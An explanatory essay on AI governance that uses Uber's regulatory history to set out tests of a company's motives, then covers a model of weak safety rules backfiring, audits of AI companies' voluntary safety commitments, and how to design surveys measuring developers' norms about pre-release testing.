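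Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in 2010 as UberCab. That October, city and state officials ordered it to stop running an unlicensed taxi service. The company dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. At first it used licensed drivers, while rivals such as Lyft let people carry passengers in their own cars. In April 2013 Uber's chief executive, Travis Kalanick, announced that the company would do the same wherever a rival had operated for 30 days without officials taking action against its drivers. California legalised these services five months later, with conditions on insurance and background checks.

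When New York's mayor proposed limiting Uber's growth in 2015, the company added a feature to its app that showed the long waits it said the limit would cause, and the city shelved the plan. In 2016 Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum campaign against fingerprint checks for drivers in Austin, Texas. They lost and left the city, then returned a year later when the state overrode Austin's rule.

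All of that happened in public, but Uber also deceived inspectors. In 2017 the *New York Times* reported that the company had used a tool called Greyball to identify officials who might be trying to catch its drivers, and had shown them a false version of the app.

Uber had a commercial motive for criticizing taxi rules, but those rules did limit competition, and many passengers got cheaper and quicker rides from Uber. A regulator therefore has to judge a company's objection on its merits as well as ask why the company made it.

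### Four tests of motive

Outsiders have to judge a company's motives indirectly. They can check whether the company objected before it had money at stake, accepted losses, offered another safeguard, and kept to its principle when doing so hurt it.

A company's objection to a rule is more convincing if it was raised before the company stood to gain. Kalanick's announcement was unconvincing by this test, because Uber's rivals were already winning customers with the cheaper service. Objections from most large AI developers will be unconvincing too, since these companies were selling models before legislators proposed the first frontier laws. But their founders and researchers may have published views on government control much earlier, which a regulator can look for.

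Accepting a loss is also evidence of principle, but only if the company could foresee the loss. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract when it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Within days, Anthropic had risen to the top of Apple's download charts, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Anthropic could hardly have counted on that gain, so the gain doesn't show that it refused for the publicity. Uber's departure from Austin is harder to interpret. The company lost a market for a year, but by leaving it also warned other cities that they might lose its service if they passed a similar rule.

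A company that objects to a test on principle should be able to propose a better one, run it and let outsiders see the result. Google's release of an updated "Deep Think" mode for its Gemini 3 model in February 2026 shows why outsiders need to see the result. Gallagher reports that the update scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, against 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model still applied, then added that Google had run further tests and found the update safe. Those tests may have been thorough, but outsiders had only Google's statement as evidence.

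The most demanding test is whether a company applies its principle even when doing so hurts the company. If Halden argues that evaluation science is too immature for a legal duty, it should be equally cautious about using its own evaluations to conclude that a model is safe. The French developer Mistral, which publishes open-weight models, objected to a few companies deciding "behind closed doors" what is safe for everyone else. But it had published no safety framework and didn't answer the Future of Life Institute's survey. Mistral could reply that anyone can test its models without such documents.

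Anthropic has a mixed record on this test. It dropped its promise to pause development unilaterally and blamed competition. If competition was the real obstacle, Anthropic should support limits that bind every developer, and it later asked California to let courts block risky models, including its own. The Future of Life Institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have said they would support a slowdown or pause, but only if their main competitors stopped too. This conditional support commits them to little, although a pause by one company alone might also achieve little.

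These tests can help the regulator decide what to do next, although they can't score a company's sincerity, and a company may object for both principled and commercial reasons. If Halden has published a good alternative test and already uses it, accepting that test may end the dispute. If Halden has offered no alternative and hidden its conduct, explaining the law better probably won't help.

### A backfire without resentment

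A rule can make AI less safe even if nobody resents it. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a generalist company that makes a general-purpose AI system and a specialist company that then adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. Each company decides how much safety to add, and they share the revenue, which rises with the final product's safety.

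In the simplest version, with revenue split equally, each company's payoff is

½ × final safety − (own contribution)²

The table applies this formula to three situations, using rules that Laufer and colleagues analyse.

| Rule | Generalist adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Generalist's payoff | Specialist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
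| Generalist must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Without the law, the generalist has a reason to contribute, because if it added nothing, the specialist would still add only 0.25 and the generalist's payoff would fall to 0.125. Once the law requires the specialist to reach 0.49, the generalist can stop contributing and let the specialist reach that level alone, which leaves the product slightly less safe than it was without the law.

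A lower minimum can reduce safety more. With the same payoffs, a minimum of 0.38 would reduce final safety to 0.38, about a quarter below the level without a rule. A minimum below 0.375 would change nothing, because the generalist would do better by contributing as before. A minimum above 0.5 can't backfire in this way. Rules for both companies can leave both better off, because each can invest knowing that the other must invest too.

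Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever the two companies in this simple model share revenue, at least one weak rule for specialists backfires. But the model assumes that companies always obey the rule and that customers pay more for safer products. Laufer explains in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure the effect of any existing law. The frontier laws in California and New York regulate the makers of general-purpose models, so the risk of backfiring is greater for a law that covers only applications.

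A regulator can distinguish this effect from reactance by checking which company reduced its effort. In the model, the regulated specialist does more, while the unregulated generalist does less. A company angered by a rule imposed on it would reduce its own effort. The finished product could become less safe in either case, so the regulator needs records from both companies. Extending the rule to the generalist should also fix a problem caused by incentives, but it might make an angry company angrier.

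### Audits of voluntary promises

Researchers have more experience auditing voluntary promises than compliance with frontier AI laws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence that companies had kept promises they made in 2023 and 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the commitments in companies' safety frameworks, and *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) checked whether companies disclosed changes to those frameworks. The Future of Life Institute graded companies' safety practices more broadly.

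| Audit | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 30 yes-or-no indicators for 16 companies, based on what they had published by the end of 2024 | Average 53%; OpenAI highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 weighted criteria for 12 frameworks, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power | Median 18%; Anthropic highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8% |
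| Zhu | 710 commitments traced across 12 pairs of consecutive versions | Companies' accounts didn't identify 64% of material changes; 75% of traced changes weakened or removed a commitment |
| Future of Life Institute | Seven experts graded nine companies, using evidence on 37 indicators up to June 2026 | Anthropic C+; OpenAI and Google DeepMind C; Meta D+; Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud D−; xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral F |

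Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring whether companies kept their promises. Two researchers separately scored each company on each indicator, agreed 75.6 per cent of the time, and resolved their disagreements with their colleagues. A company scored zero on an indicator if the researchers found too little public evidence, so a zero doesn't prove a broken promise. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but some may have kept their security measures secret for good reason. High scores can mislead too. The average for marking AI-generated images and audio was 92 per cent, partly because companies that made no such models got full marks.

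Companies that signed the promises in July 2023 scored 69 per cent on average, and those that signed in September scored 45 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the promises better. If so, companies with high scores may have acted the same way without signing.

Stelling and colleagues graded companies' promises rather than their conduct, so a company could keep every promise in its framework and still score 20 per cent. They found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important decisions, including whether to pause development. An auditor would struggle to tell whether a company had broken such a promise. Better wording is possible, because a framework that combined the best practice from all 12 companies would score 54 per cent.

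Zhu's figure of 64 per cent is based on a strict standard, and it falls to 30 per cent if companies get credit for naming the kind of commitment that changed without saying how. Companies failed to identify 70 per cent of weakenings but only 52 per cent of strengthenings. There is no obvious reason why staff would accidentally miss more weakenings than strengthenings, but the gap doesn't prove that anyone meant to hide them. An AI system from Anthropic's Claude family did the first round of coding, and no second person coded the changes independently.

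Zhu's records show that a company can weaken a promise without hiding the change. Anthropic has published a marked-up copy of every revision to its Responsible Scaling Policy since version 2.2, so readers could see that it had dropped its promise to pause. By contrast, xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, and Zhu recommends also requiring a list of every change. A drafter could add that duty with little effort, and it would make quiet weakening much easier to spot.

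The Future of Life Institute's grades depend more on judgement. The experts could weight the evidence as they liked, and the institute couldn't verify companies' claims. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of the graders share its concerns. The institute's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause is easier to check, because readers can compare the documents.

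Some companies have failed to keep even simple promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for severe risks before a summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025) found that most did not fully keep that promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that outside checks on whether companies follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there is no standard external audit.

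### Asking developers about a norm

An audit can show that Halden ran a test, but to measure a norm, researchers have to ask people what they believe. They could ask staff at several companies how many of their peers' employers run serious biological tests before a release. They could also describe an untested release and ask how acceptable most peers would consider it. The researchers would pay people for matching others' answers, as in Lane and colleagues' experiments.

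The researchers should ask about models just above and just below the legal threshold, before and after the law. In this invented example, the figures show how many respondents expect their peers to disapprove of an untested release.

| Model | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the threshold | 50% | 70% | +20 points |
| Just below the threshold | 48% | 58% | +10 points |

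Disapproval rose by 10 points more above the threshold than below it, and that difference is the best estimate of how much disapproval crossing the threshold adds. The 10-point rise below the threshold could come from a recent accident, or from the law making all testing seem more important. If disapproval below the threshold had instead fallen to 40 per cent, the law might have made it more respectable to release smaller models untested.

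Respondents who are paid for matching each other's answers may choose the legal threshold because it is the obvious place for everyone's answers to change, even if they think few colleagues care about it. Researchers can check for this by including a cut-off with no legal meaning and by asking respondents, without a reward, what they themselves think. They could also ask whether each respondent would sign off on the release.

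The first survey has to take place before legislators announce the bill, because the debate could change opinions long before the law takes effect. A university should keep the answers confidential. Otherwise, staff may give the answers their employer wants, and the employer may worry that the regulator will use the answers as evidence.

### How many people to ask

Forceful wording and reactance had a correlation of .20 in the experiments on messages. Suppose researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of that size among developers, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. A standard formula gives the number of people they need:

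((1.96 + 0.84) ÷ 0.2027)² + 3 ≈ 194

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent chance. The 0.2027 is the correlation of .20 after a standard adjustment, ½ × ln(1.2 ÷ 0.8).

There are far fewer than 194 frontier companies. A study that treated each of 12 companies as one observation could reliably detect only correlations of about .73 or more, much larger than most effects in this field. Researchers therefore have to survey staff.

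But people at the same company share managers, training and news, so their answers tend to be alike. If m people answer at each company and ρ measures how similar colleagues' answers are, the survey is worth roughly

total respondents ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent answers. With 20 people at each of ten companies and a ρ of 0.1, 200 respondents are worth only about 69. Adding more staff doesn't solve the problem, because ten companies with that ρ can never provide the equivalent of more than 100 independent answers. If ρ were only 0.02, 32 people at each company would be enough.

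This limit matters most when researchers compare companies, for example to see whether staff at companies that have paid fines resent the law more. It matters much less when each person judges releases on both sides of the threshold, because their company's general influence affects both answers. Researchers who survey ten companies can therefore test the threshold's effect fairly well, but will struggle to explain why staff at one company are more defiant than staff at another.

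### Other reasons for a change in conduct

If Halden doubles its testing after the law takes effect, the law may not be the reason. Researchers should look for evidence of at least four other causes.

- Incidents: a serious failure can make every developer more careful, including those the law doesn't cover. The change will probably focus on the kind of failure that occurred, as OpenAI's request for a stronger SB 53 did after the Hugging Face attack.
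- Competition: a company may weaken its safeguards because a rival is ahead. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", as Gallagher reports. Changes for this reason should follow rivals' releases more closely than legal deadlines.
- Customers: large buyers may demand test results, in which case the new requirements should appear in contracts, including contracts with buyers in places without such a law.
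- Political change: a company may test more because it expects a stricter law, or less because it expects repeal. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws, which gave developers a reason to put off spending on compliance.

Most frontier developers sell their models almost everywhere, so it is hard to judge a law's effect by comparing companies it covers with companies it doesn't. The EU's rules allow a comparison within a single company, because models on sale before August 2025 have longer to comply than newer ones. A company's older and newer models face the same rivals and the same politics, so a difference in their documentation would be better evidence that the law mattered. However, companies also spend less effort on models they are about to replace, which could produce the same difference.

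Researchers have another opportunity in Illinois, where the requirement to hire independent auditors starts in January 2028. Until then, they can record how many hours each developer spends on tests, how often a bad result delays a launch and how many bad results the developer publishes. They will need those figures to tell whether the auditors changed anything.
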